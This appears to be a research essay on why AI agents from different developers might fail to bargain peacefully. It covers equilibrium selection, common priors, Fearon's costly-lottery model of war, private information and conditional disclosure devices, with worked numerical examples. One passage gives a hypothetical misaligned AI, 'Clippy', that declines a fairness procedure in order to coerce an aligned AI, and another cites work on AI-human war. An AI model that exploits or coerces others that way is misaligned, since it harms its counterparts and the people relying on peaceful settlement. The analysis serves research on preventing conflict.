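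Alice could add adjusting strategies to her list of what Bob might do. But her best response to the longer list may be a strategy missing from Bob's list of what she might do. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, identified this as an obstacle to deriving equilibrium from learning by cautious players. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result, showing that in a large class of repeated games no beliefs satisfy three conditions at once. Roughly, the beliefs would have to cover a varied range of strategies (diversity), let the players learn to predict each other within that range (learnability), and leave each player's best response inside it (consistency).

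Miller and Sanchirico (1996) came to a similar doubt about the result's relevance through an alternative proof, which isolates the role of one condition, that the players agree from the start on which events are possible. The players' opinions converge because of this agreement, but the agreement is already part of the coordination that the theorem is supposed to explain.

If Alice and Bob bargain only once and the stakes are high, Alice can learn about Bob only from his dealings with others. DiGiovanni argues that this evidence leaves Bob's strategy underdetermined, because Bob based his earlier choices on beliefs about other agents that he has since revised, and the stakes may have been much lower.

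Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* treats a general form of this problem, in which several models of an agent fit the same data. For example, suppose Bob has given way in 20 small disputes. He may always give way to hard demands, or he may do so only when little is at stake. Both hypotheses predict all 20 cases perfectly, so the data don't change how likely Alice thinks each one is, and what she should do when more is at stake depends on her prior. She should make a soft demand if she began by thinking the hypotheses equally likely, but should risk a fight by making a hard one if she began at nine to one in favour of the first.

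An agent may also prefer not to learn, as Bob did when Alice's program could punish him for looking. DiGiovanni knows of no standard justification for equilibrium that takes this incentive into account.

### Whether they could reason their way there

Even if Alice and Bob are both rational, Alice may not be able to predict Bob's strategy without data by imagining herself in his position. David Pearce objected to this method in 1984, in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, because it assumes Bob has only one rational choice. If he has several reasonable strategies, her expectation can be wrong without either of them being irrational. Pearce had in mind situations without precedent, such as nuclear war between superpowers, where the players can't rely on tradition to know what to expect.

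Pearce and Douglas Bernheim separately published an alternative in the same year. A strategy is *rationalisable* if a rational player could choose it while believing that the other player is rational, that the other believes the same about them, and so on. In the 60/40 game, Alice can be hard because she expects Bob to be soft. She can expect this because she thinks he expects her to be hard. He might expect that because he thinks she expects him to be soft, and each further belief can be justified in the same way. Similar reasoning supports the soft demand, so all four cells of the game are consistent with common knowledge of rationality, including the one where both get nothing.

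If Alice expects Bob to make the soft demand exactly 80% of the time, both demands give her an expected payoff of 48, so she has no reason to make the soft one with probability 0.8 rather than 0.5 or 0. This makes the mixed equilibrium an odd one for a player to reach by reasoning, even though it is the only equilibrium that treats the players alike.

DiGiovanni replies to the introspection defence that rational agents probably come in clusters. Agents in the same cluster reason alike in fine detail and can predict each other, but they can't predict agents in other clusters, even though none of them is making a clear mistake.

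### What a model can predict without equilibrium

Modellers can also defend assuming equilibrium on the practical ground that it yields definite answers. DiGiovanni compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, and prefers a view that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1996. For Stalnaker, choosing rationally among other agents requires no special concept of rationality. Other agents' actions are facts about an uncertain world, like natural disasters, and their goals matter to Alice only because they help her predict what they will do. The modeller then has to ask which beliefs agents would plausibly have, for instance by considering which demands stand out as obvious or which beliefs training would favour.

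Economists often handle uncertainty about an opponent with *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which players are unsure of each other's private facts, such as strength, but know how each possible type of opponent would act. DiGiovanni considers this an improvement but not enough, because Bob chooses his program strategically and Alice is uncertain about that choice too.

Dropping the equilibrium assumption makes predictions much less precise, as the first two rows of the table show, but some conclusions still hold. Rationality alone implies defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without commitments. In the 60/40 game, it also implies that Alice and Bob won't fight if each thinks the other is less than 80% likely to be soft. A modeller with good reasons to expect beliefs in that range can predict peace without claiming that the beliefs are accurate.

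Equilibrium's definite answers can also be strange. Suppose a fight now gives Alice −50 instead of 0. She should then be hard only if she is more than 90% sure that Bob will be soft, so for any spread of possible beliefs she will be hard no more often than before, and usually less often. In the mixed equilibrium, however, Alice is still soft 80% of the time, because that keeps Bob indifferent. Her greater potential loss instead makes Bob soft more often, 90% of the time. A model that starts from beliefs gives a more plausible answer here, though it doesn't specify how Bob will respond if he learns of her new payoff.

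### Agents from different developers

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) places the problem earlier, when developers choose which systems to release. Each developer releases a learning system that acts for it from then on, and the choice of system is its move in a larger game with many equilibria. In Clifton's example, an asymmetric version of Chicken repeated forever, the players could take turns getting the better outcome, for average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. They could instead mix the two outcomes in a ratio of twelve to seven, so that both get the same average. Each arrangement is fair by some standard, and each can be an equilibrium if the players punish departures from it.

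Suppose two developers train their agents separately until each population has settled on a fair and stable way to play. In the 60/40 game, one population might give 60 to whichever agent asked first, and the other to whichever agent has the greater need. Within each population, agents never fight and average 50. When agents from different populations meet, each follows its own population's rule. If the two rules are unrelated and each favours either agent half the time, both agents are hard in a quarter of meetings and both are soft in another quarter. The average payoff falls to 37.5, below the 40 that either agent could have secured by always being soft.

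Each developer could test its own agents against one another for years without seeing a fight. Clifton concludes that judging how safely an agent will behave requires knowing how the agents it will meet form beliefs and what they consider fair.

Priors raise the same difficulty. Clifton's example is a threat whose target doesn't know whether the threatener is committed. In the 60/40 game, Bob should give way if he thinks the chance that Alice has locked in her demand is above 20%. Suppose Alice thinks he puts it at 30%, so she locks in 60 and expects him to give way. He actually puts it at 10%, so he refuses and they fight. If they had shared a prior of 30%, Bob would have given way. If they had shared a prior of 10%, Alice would have known that he wouldn't and left her demand open. They avoid the fight with either prior, as long as both agents use it and know that they do.

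Economists often assume a common prior without much discussion. Clifton thinks nobody can expect agents built by different developers to share one, particularly if an agent's "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. The agents might also model the dispute as different games.

The developers could respond by building a single agent together, choosing their agents jointly, or agreeing only on a procedure for the most dangerous disputes. The procedure couldn't just average the agents' reported probabilities, because Bob would understate his belief that Alice is committed. Clifton suggests agreeing in advance on a rule for scoring how well a probability fits the evidence both sides can see, then using whichever probability scores best.

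A commenter on Clifton's post objected that developers who can coordinate this closely might as well deploy one agent. This is a fair objection to a plan to choose whole learning systems jointly, but it is weaker against the narrow procedure, because rival developers could accept that procedure while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

### Whether capable agents would all make fair demands

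A more optimistic view is that developers needn't coordinate because sufficiently capable agents will all end up reasoning the same way. Each will then see that if it makes a fair demand, the others will too. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni accepts that capable agents may converge on the best methods for many problems, but gives three reasons to doubt that they will do so in bargaining.

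Agents may enter high-stakes disputes well before they are capable enough to converge on the same answers. Even agents that share a decision theory as an ideal may reach different answers because they model the dispute differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. How well a bargaining method works also depends on the other agents it is used against. An agent that has mostly met opponents who give in easily will learn to demand more than one that has mostly met opponents who never yield.

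These reasons count against near-universal convergence, but moderate demands need much less than that. Suppose Alice thinks there is a chance *c* that Bob reasons exactly as she does and will therefore make the same demand. Otherwise he chooses independently, and she is 90% sure that he will be soft. Her expected payoffs are

- hard: 54(1 − *c*)
- soft: 50*c* + 49(1 − *c*) = 49 + *c*

and the soft demand is better if *c* is above about 9%. With demands of 90 and 10, *c* would have to exceed 41%. This calculation treats Alice's choice as evidence about Bob's, which is the disputed step in decision theory. If she accepts it, a modest chance of meeting an agent like herself is enough to make her cautious in the 60/40 game, though not when she could win nearly everything.

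A commenter on DiGiovanni's post pointed out that agents might make moderate demands for a simpler reason: they have evidence that most others accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agrees that this matters, and expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones because more agents will accept them. But an agent that sees others avoiding conflict can use the same evidence to justify a high demand.

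Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way for agents to limit the damage when they disagree about what is fair. Each agent works down a list of fallback outcomes instead of refusing an unfair offer outright. Each step down the list lowers its own payoff and, slightly, the other agent's. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent that considers (100, 100) fair would next accept (98, 99), then (96, 98). If the two agents' ideas of fairness aren't too far apart, their lists meet at an outcome that loses some value but is better than a fight.

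Suppose Alice and Bob can claim any share and throw away part of the resource, and that each unit an agent gives up also costs the other 0.1. Their lists then meet at these payoffs:

| Alice claims | Bob claims | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 60 | 38.9 | 48.9 |
| 60 | 60 | 37.8 | 37.8 |

If Alice claims half, Bob gets slightly less by claiming 60 than by claiming 50, so he has no reason to overreach. If both overreach, they still keep about three-quarters of the resource between them. This avoids a defect of the simpler rule, which made demanding 60 more attractive by giving each agent 20 when both did so.

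DiGiovanni accepts all this for agents who have agreed to the procedure, but objects that one of them may not agree. In the example, a misaligned AI called Clippy is confident that an aligned AI called Friendly will back down if the alternative is a ruinous fight. Once both adopt the procedure, Friendly can claim more without fearing such a fight, so Clippy refuses to take part. Similarly, if Bob is 90% sure that Alice would back down without the procedure, the hard demand has an expected payoff of 54 for him. Under the procedure, he can get at most 50 if Alice claims half. He therefore declines the procedure whenever he is more than 83% sure that she would back down without it.

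Alice could promise not to claim more under the procedure than she would have claimed without it. Bob would then have to verify how she would have behaved in a situation that never arose, which DiGiovanni expects to be harder than verifying most commitments. The procedure therefore works best between agents who aren't confident of winning, and may not restrain an agent who is.

### How language models predict and respond to each other

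The remaining defence of assuming equilibrium is that real agents behave as it predicts. DiGiovanni replies that people routinely depart from it, even in games with few strategies. Language models seem to behave differently. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of experiments, concludes that in bargaining and coordination games the models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than people.

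That summary combines things that can conflict. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and the other, the responder, either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The standard equilibrium for selfish players gives the responder almost nothing, so a proposer can't become both fairer and closer to equilibrium. One study in the review found that agents with stronger reasoning moved towards the theoretical solution and away from human results.

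The review also covers the beauty contest, in which players guess numbers and the guess closest to some fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. The equilibrium guess is the lowest number allowed, and language models came closer to it than the participants in the original experiments did. In another experiment, people guessed significantly lower against language models than against other people, which suggests that they expected more sophisticated opponents. But the standard solution in both games is essentially unique, so a player can find it by reasoning alone. Alice and Bob's game has three equilibria, and neither player can work out which one the other expects in this way.

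*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) separately examines the steps from observation to belief to action and finds that the links between them break down. To test beliefs about an opponent, the researchers generated random payoffs between 0 and 10 and simulated up to 30 rounds of play between two randomly chosen policies. To test knowledge of equilibrium, they gave the models no history and used zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

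Both tests are easier than bargaining in one respect, so a model could pass them and still clash with Bob. The simulated opponent's policy never changed, so its past behaviour was a fair guide to its future behaviour. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one player is a best response to any equilibrium strategy for the other, so neither player is worse off if they choose different equilibria.

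*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) removes the need to predict how an opponent reasons by describing it in the prompt. A model is asked to demand a whole number from a prize of 20. The simplest opponent is greedy, the next one best-responds to a greedy player, and so on through ten levels. If the demands exceed 20, the player with the lower demand still gets 80% of it. The best reply to a greedy demand of 20 is therefore 19, worth 15.2, and the best reply to 19 is 18. This continues down to 11, where the best reply is 9. Every level has a different best reply, so a model's demand shows how well it reasoned from the description. The design includes four games and calls for 3,200 trials for each of four models. It can show whether a model acts sensibly on a belief that the prompt supplies, but Alice has to form her own belief.

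In free-form negotiation, an agent can also infer what the other side wants without making use of it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tests whether agents that can infer a counterpart's preferences use that knowledge to adapt their bargaining to the counterpart over time. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares people with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People inferred their opponent's position and adapted smoothly, while the models kept to offers at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, regardless of how much leverage they had.

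An agent like that is easy to predict, but two of them may never make compatible demands. Other models did nearly the reverse in a different game. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had several players trade coloured chips that each valued privately. Language models made concessionary proposals, which other language models usually accepted. Statistical agents that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule made aggressive proposals, had many of them rejected, and still earned the most. The language models' habit of conceding avoided conflict among themselves, but it also made hard bargaining more profitable, just as the hard demand is the better choice in the 60/40 game once more than 80% of opponents are soft.

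Greater capability doesn't clearly remove this temptation. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games in which groups of up to ten models, drawn from over 30, divided items, bargained over treaties or set a shared budget. More capable models increased the group's total and also took more from weaker counterparts. Gaps in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. The larger totals support the hope that better agents waste less, but the finding about weaker counterparts comes from unequal pairings, and Alice has more reason to worry about a Bob as capable as she is.

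Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, come closest to Clifton's picture, in which each developer's move is its choice of agent. They treated the choice of language model as a strategy in a larger game, estimated that game's payoffs from negotiations over how to divide a set of items, and identified its equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no developer would gain by switching to another of the models tested. This condition is weaker than requiring the agents to predict each other, and a developer could meet it with an agent that cannot predict what the other side will demand.

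## Private information about strength and resolve

Even if Alice knew exactly how Bob reasons, she might not know how much a fight would harm him or how likely he is to win it. If he knows these things and she doesn't, they are his private information. Not knowing them can make it rational for her to risk a fight she would otherwise avoid.

### War as a costly lottery

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* models war as a costly lottery. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Both prefer a settlement to war if A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This interval is the *bargaining range*, and it always exists because both costs are positive.

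In Fearon's example, two people can agree on a split of $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. The expected value of fighting is $30 for each, so both would do better with any split from 31/69 to 69/31.

Fearon's result that there is a range of settlements both sides prefer to war assumes that the prize is divisible, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that both accept there is one true probability of winning, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side has to know where the range ends. Fearon asks why rational states would fail to agree on a settlement within it.

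### When a risky demand is rational

Suppose Alice and Bob dispute a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. War costs Alice 20, so it is worth 30 to her. It costs Bob either 5 or 25, and only he knows which, so it is worth either 45 or 25 to him. Alice makes one demand, and Bob either accepts it or goes to war.

If she demands 55, Bob gets 45 and accepts whatever his cost. If she demands 75, he gets 25, and only the high-cost Bob accepts. Let *h* be her probability that his cost is high. Her expected payoffs are

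- demand 55: 55
- demand 75: 75*h* + 30(1 − *h*) = 30 + 45*h*

and she should demand 75 when *h* is above about 0.56. At 70%, for example, the higher demand is worth 61.5 to her, so she makes it and accepts a 30% risk of war. If war comes, she gets 30, when she could have had 55 by asking for less.

Uncertainty about strength can have the same effect. Suppose Alice knows that Bob's cost is 5 but not whether he would win 50% or 30% of the time. War is again worth 45 or 25 to him. Only the stronger Bob refuses a demand for 75, so she still gets 30 if they fight, and the threshold is still 0.56.

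The threshold depends on Alice's own cost, falling to 0.33 if war costs her 5 and to 0.2 if it costs her nothing. Fearon proves a more general version for a continuous range of possible costs for B. Under a mild condition on the distribution of those costs, A's best demand always carries some risk of war if A's own cost is low enough.

The model also assumes that the player who lacks information makes the only demand. If Bob made it instead, he would ask for 70, because he knows that war is worth 30 to Alice. She would accept, so they would never fight.

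### Why Alice can't just ask

Alice could ask Bob what a war would cost him, but he would say 5 in either case, because that answer gets him a lower demand. Fearon shows that if B's announcement costs nothing and A doesn't randomise, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war stays the same.

Fearon's historical example is July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Three days earlier, their secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

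A signal is more convincing if a bluffer would be reluctant to send it. Mobilising troops can show resolve because it creates a risk of war, which a state unwilling to fight would rather avoid. Such signals can therefore raise the chance of war as well as lower it.

### What a better procedure can and can't fix

In the example, a rule that fixed Alice's demand at 55 would always prevent war. More generally, if both sides know each side's chance of winning and only their costs are private, both do better with a split in proportion to those chances than with war, whatever their costs. Alice risks war because she expects more from the higher demand than from such a rule.

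In other cases, no procedure is enough. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study a seller and a buyer who haggle over one object, each knowing only what it is worth to themselves. They assume that

- the two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in an interval, with the two intervals overlapping
- both players are risk neutral
- either can refuse to take part if, knowing their own value, they expect to lose by it
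- no outsider subsidises the deal.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object is sold exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The seller gains by overstating the object's value and the buyer by understating it, and paying both enough to be honest would take more than the total gains from trade.

The loss can be moderate. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. This prevents 44% of the worthwhile trades but loses only 16% of the total gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss is at most half the possible gain whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

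The theorem doesn't cover Alice and Bob's dispute, where one player has a secret with two possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample with two possible values on each side. The seller values the object at 1 or 4 and the buyer at 0 or 3, each with equal probability, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

A similar impossibility can arise in war when both sides have private information about strength. Suppose Alice and Bob are each equally likely to be strong or weak. Equally strong agents have an even chance of winning, a strong agent beats a weak one 90% of the time, and war reduces each agent's payoff by *c*. A strong agent therefore wins 70% of the time, so it won't accept less than 70 − *c* on average.

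A scheme meant to always keep the peace would split the prize equally between agents who report the same strength and otherwise give *x* to the one who reports being strong. A strong agent then averages (50 + *x*)/2, so it will accept the scheme rather than fight only if *x* is at least 90 − 2*c*. A weak agent averages (150 − *x*)/2 if it is honest and (50 + *x*)/2 if it claims to be strong, so it will lie unless *x* is at most 50. Both conditions can hold only if *c* is at least 20. If *c* is lower, the agents need some way to check each other's claims to be sure of avoiding war.

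### When concealment unravels

Suppose Bob can prove his cost of war. A low-cost Bob will do so if Alice leaves him slightly more than the 45 he could get by fighting. Alice can then conclude that a Bob who stays silent has a high cost, and demand 75 from him. With more than two possible costs, the argument repeats. The lowest-cost Bob proves his cost, then the next lowest has a reason to distinguish himself from those who remain, and so on until Alice can work out every Bob's cost. Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman and Milgrom published versions of the argument in 1981.

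*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists cases in which it fails. One is that Alice may not know whether Bob can prove anything. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob's cost is high. If no Bob can prove his cost, she demands 55 and they never fight. If half of all Bobs can prove their cost, the low-cost ones among them do so, and the chance that a silent Bob has a high cost rises to two-thirds. She therefore demands 75 from every silent Bob, and the low-cost Bobs who could not prove their cost fight her, which raises the chance of war from zero to 25%.

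Unravelling can also fail because proof uses resources. If Bob must spend 3 units to prove his cost of fighting, and Alice leaves him only 1 unit more than he could get by fighting, he will say nothing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton focus on a different obstacle, which is that the proof may reveal too much. In their example, one country doesn't know whether its rival's army is strong or weak. The rival also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess the army will learn where it is.

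The same problem can arise for Alice and Bob. Suppose an attack on Bob's weak point gains Alice 10 and costs him 15, while an attack on the wrong place costs her 12. She won't attack blindly, because she would lose 1 on average. If a low-cost Bob lets her inspect him, she learns that his cost is low and demands only 55, but she also attacks the weak point, which leaves him with 30. If he refuses inspection and she thinks a high cost is more than 56% likely, she demands 75, so he fights and gets 45.

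### Disclosure on conditions

Bob would be willing to reveal everything if Alice first bound herself not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this with devices that respond to each other, like the programs in a program game. Each device determines whether to disclose its owner's private information and what action to take, depending on the other player's device. In their equilibrium, each device discloses if the other is its intended counterpart, and both then carry out an agreed outcome that depends on the facts disclosed. If a player submits a different device, the other device punishes that player and reveals nothing.

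Bob's device could therefore reveal his cost and his weak point only if Alice's device leaves the weak point alone and demands no more than an agreed amount for each cost. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome in equilibrium, including efficient ones, provided that each player, knowing only their own private information, expects at least as much from it as they would get if punished. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply here because a device can require proof, so a player can't gain by lying.

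They also build a version with programs that simulate each other, extending Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cheats can exploit the small probability ε that each program discloses or cooperates without checking, but gains at most (1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. If that payoff is 100, the player can gain at most about 2 when ε is 1% and about 11 when ε is 5%.

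The proof assumes that disclosed information is true, that commitments bind, and that the players share a random signal and a common prior about each other's private information. In some disputes they may not need the common prior. Suppose the agreed outcome gives a strong agent 90 against a weak one and gives two equally strong agents 50 each. If each agent does better in every possible pairing than it would by fighting, both have a reason to take part whatever they believed beforehand. They still have to agree, once they know the facts, on how likely each side is to win.

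Clifton concludes that agents who don't disclose conditionally must be unable to. This is too strong because, as in program games, the agents' devices may be incompatible. Alice might set hers to demand 75 from a high-cost Bob while Bob sets his to offer only 70, so disclosure can fail even though both agents were willing to disclose.

### Whether advanced agents could do this

Clifton suggests that agents who let each other inspect copies of themselves could have the copies send back only what the agents need to reach a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a secure box where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside it. If a copy tries to send out something that the other agent's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Without such a precaution, an agent that shares its code to prove a commitment may also reveal secrets in the code.

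DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the abilities their model requires, and they treat the result as an upper bound on what agents could achieve. Agents from different developers might also be unable to understand each other's devices without deliberate coordination.

Clifton points out that running expensive simulations of an agent may be the only way to find out how willing it is to fight. If Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob's cost of fighting is high, her expected payoff is 61.5 without knowing his cost and would be 69 if she could learn it for certain, so she will pay at most 7.5 for the simulations.

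She may also doubt that Bob has shown her his real private information. Suppose she initially thinks his cost is equally likely to be high or low, and an inspection reports which it is, with equal accuracy in both cases. She always demands 55 after a "low" report.

| Chance that the report is right | Alice's demand after a "high" report | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 0% |
| 60% | 75 | 20% |
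| 70% | 75 | 15% |
| 90% | 75 | 5% |
| 100% | 75 | 0% |

Inspections of intermediate accuracy give Alice enough confidence to take a risk, while a useless or perfect inspection keeps the peace. This supports Clifton's warning that small improvements in disclosure could make conflict worse. However, the result depends on Alice's initial confidence. If it had been 70%, an inspection that was right 70% of the time would have reduced the chance of war from 30% to 9%.

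Time pressure is another obstacle. Suppose Bob's chance of winning falls from 50% to 40% while he builds a more transparent successor. If his cost of war is low, his value for war falls from 45 to 35. Once he has proved that his cost is low, Alice can demand 65, leaving him 35. He could have secured at least 45 by staying opaque and fighting if necessary.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure, so two sides may disagree about who would win. Goldstein is writing about conflict between AI and humans, and some of the reasons apply mainly to that case. For example, weapons affect humans and computer hardware differently, and the two sides make decisions at different speeds. Other reasons would also apply to conflict between AIs. Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory, the fighting might take forms with no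 track record, and AI systems are hard to interpret and can behave unpredictably in new situations.

A strength that is hard to measure isn't necessarily private information. If Alice and Bob are equally ignorant, they may both put Alice's chance of winning at 50% and settle. Goldstein recognises this and adds that AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently. Two AIs with similar training might differ less. If they did differ, disclosure might not help, because they would already have the same facts. Bob also can't disclose his strength if he doesn't know it himself. Under the strict definition of rationality that Fearon uses, disagreeing over the same evidence is a failure of reasoning, and Fearon suspects that such failures may matter more than private information about military strength.

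Advanced agents are most likely to overcome private information when the relevant fact is narrow and easy to check, such as how much computing capacity Bob controls. If Bob can prove this without revealing his weak point, he may not need a conditional device. Willingness to fight is harder to prove because it may depend on the whole agent.

### Whether private information changes the choice of remedy

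The example somewhat supports DiGiovanni's expectation that leaving private information out of the 2026 model makes no qualitative difference to remedies such as safe Pareto improvements. Alice demands 75 if she is 70% sure that Bob will accept, whether she is unsure of his cost or his strategy. A remedy that makes failed demands less harmful can help in both cases, and Clifton expects surrogate goals to reduce the damage from threats carried out for either reason.

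Suppose Bob's losses in a war come from Alice damaging things he cares about, and a surrogate goal redirects all of that damage. If he still decides as though he would lose 5 or 25, Alice makes the same demands as before. When the chance that Bob is the high-cost type is 70%, they still fight 30% of the time, but each war now destroys 20 units instead of 25. The surrogate goal still helps, but private information makes the saving smaller than Bob's average cost of 19 would suggest, because only the low-cost Bob fights.

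Private information also makes surrogate goals harder to trust. A high-cost Bob would like a surrogate that makes him act as though war cost him only 5. He could then refuse 75 and fight, which would be worth 50 to him because the damage falls on the surrogate. If Alice doesn't know his real cost, she can't check that the surrogate matches it, so she has a reason to ignore the surrogate and threaten what he originally cared about. Clifton notes that one version of safe Pareto improvements already relies on a strong ability to disclose information, and private information is most dangerous when that ability is missing.

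Other remedies can look harmless only because the model leaves out private information. Suppose Bob's cost of war is 50% likely to be high, and a remedy reduces Alice's own cost from 20 to 5. If she knows Bob's cost, she demands exactly what he will accept, and they don't fight before or after the change. If she doesn't know it, the remedy lowers her threshold for making the higher demand from 0.56 to 0.33, so she demands 75 instead of 55. The chance of war rises from zero to 50%. DiGiovanni's model could still show a similar risk, because it allows Alice to be unsure of Bob's strategy. Reducing the cost of conflict also made the hard demand more attractive in the 60/40 game.

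Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013) argue in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* that an institution that makes war less likely may encourage states to start more disputes and to arm for them, because the risk of war discourages states from entering disputes. This is evidence against judging a remedy only by how well it settles an existing dispute. To show the effect, a model must include the decision to arm as well as private information.

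DiGiovanni's expectation is therefore most plausible for safe Pareto improvements whose terms both agents can verify. It gives less reason to prefer these improvements to better disclosure, because agents in a model without private information have nothing to disclose. Such a model can't show that a perfect inspection would prevent every war in the example, or that a mediocre one could cause some.

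## What the payoffs represent

Bob's cost of war was secret in these examples, but it was a definite number that he knew. Most bargaining models make the same assumption about their agents. Writing 60 in one of Alice's cells assumes that she ranks the outcomes in a stable order, that the gaps between her payoffs show which gambles she would accept, and that she chooses the action with the highest average payoff. Writing 0 in the conflict cell assumes that she knows what a fight would be worth to her, even if she has never been in one.

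### From resources to payoffs

The 60/40 game has so far treated units of the resource as payoffs, but Alice may value the sixtieth unit less than the first, and she may care how much Bob gets. Her threshold for being hard is L / (L + G), where L is what she loses by making the hard demand against a hard Bob (40 so far) and G is what she gains by making it against a soft Bob (10 so far).

Now suppose Alice is spiteful and subtracts half of Bob's payoff from her own. The four outcomes are then worth

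- Alice hard, Bob soft: 60 − 20 = 40
- both soft: 50 − 25 = 25
- Alice soft, Bob hard: 40 − 30 = 10
- both hard: 0

If Bob is soft with probability *q*, the hard demand is worth 40*q* to her and the soft demand is worth 25*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 15*q*. The hard demand is better when 25*q* > 10, so the threshold falls to 0.4.

If the spite weight is *s* instead of one half, Alice's gain is 10 + 10*s* and her loss is 40 − 60*s*. The loss is zero when *s* is two-thirds, because giving way to a hard Bob is then worth 40 − 40 = 0, the same as a fight. Alice then can't do worse by being hard, so the hard demand is optimal whatever she believes about Bob.

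| What Alice values | Gain from being hard if Bob is soft | Loss from being hard if Bob is hard | Threshold | Chance of conflict in the mixed equilibrium if Bob is like her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of the resource | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 4% |
| The square root of her units | 0.67 | 6.32 | 0.90 | 1% |
| The square of her units | 1,100 | 1,600 | 0.59 | 17% |
| Her units, where conflict leaves each side 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 25% |
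| Her units minus half of Bob's | 15 | 10 | 0.40 | 36% |
| Her units minus two-thirds of Bob's | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by the same positive number does not change its choices, so only the ratio of gain to loss matters. In every row but the last, Alice prefers 60 to 50, 50 to 40, and 40 to conflict. This ranking alone does not determine whether her threshold is 0.4 or 0.9.

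The square-root row describes a *risk-averse* agent, which prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and the next row describes a *risk-seeking* one. But Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that someone may choose a small sure sum because they dislike gambling or because they have little use for a large sum. Standard theory combines both reasons in one curve. This isn't a problem in the 60/40 game, but it matters if a modeller measures the curve using choices about money and then applies it to a dispute over computing capacity.

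### Preferences that make conflict more likely

Clifton considers it unlikely that an agent would lose nothing, by its own standards, from a fight. But Clifton expects milder preferences of this kind to matter, because they reduce the number of settlements that agents prefer to fighting. In Fearon's $100 example, where each person expects $30 from a fight, each would accept any share above $30. If each subtracts half of the other's payoff from their own, a fight is worth 30 − 15 = 15 to each, and a share *x* is worth *x* − (100 − *x*)/2. Each now insists on at least $43.33. The bargaining range shrinks from $40 to about $13, so a mistake about the other side is more likely to end in a fight.

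Strong spite also turns the game from Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. At a weight of 0.8, two equally spiteful agents get 10 each if both are soft and 0 each if they fight, while a lone hard player gets 28 and its soft opponent gets −8. At a weight of 1, their interests are exactly opposed, and a fight is no worse for either of them than an even split.

If Alice is *unforgiving* about 60, she would rather go on punishing Bob than accept less. Like a very spiteful agent, she will be hard whatever she believes, but unlike that agent, she doesn't care what Bob gets. A mediator could therefore satisfy her by adding 20 units to her share of 40, even if Bob kept his 60. Clifton notes that two unforgiving agents who want different settlements will act as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

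A prize can also be indivisible in value when it is physically easy to divide. Suppose Alice needs 55 units of computing capacity for a project and has no use for less. Then 50, 40 and 0 are all worth the same to her, so she risks nothing by being hard. If Bob also needs 55, no split of the 100 units satisfies both. They could toss a coin to decide who gets 60, but the loser would get no more by conceding than by fighting, so they would also need a way to bind the loser to the result. If Alice instead needs just 40 units and has no use for more, the soft demand guarantees her those 40, and she has no reason to be hard.

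### How training could produce or remove such preferences

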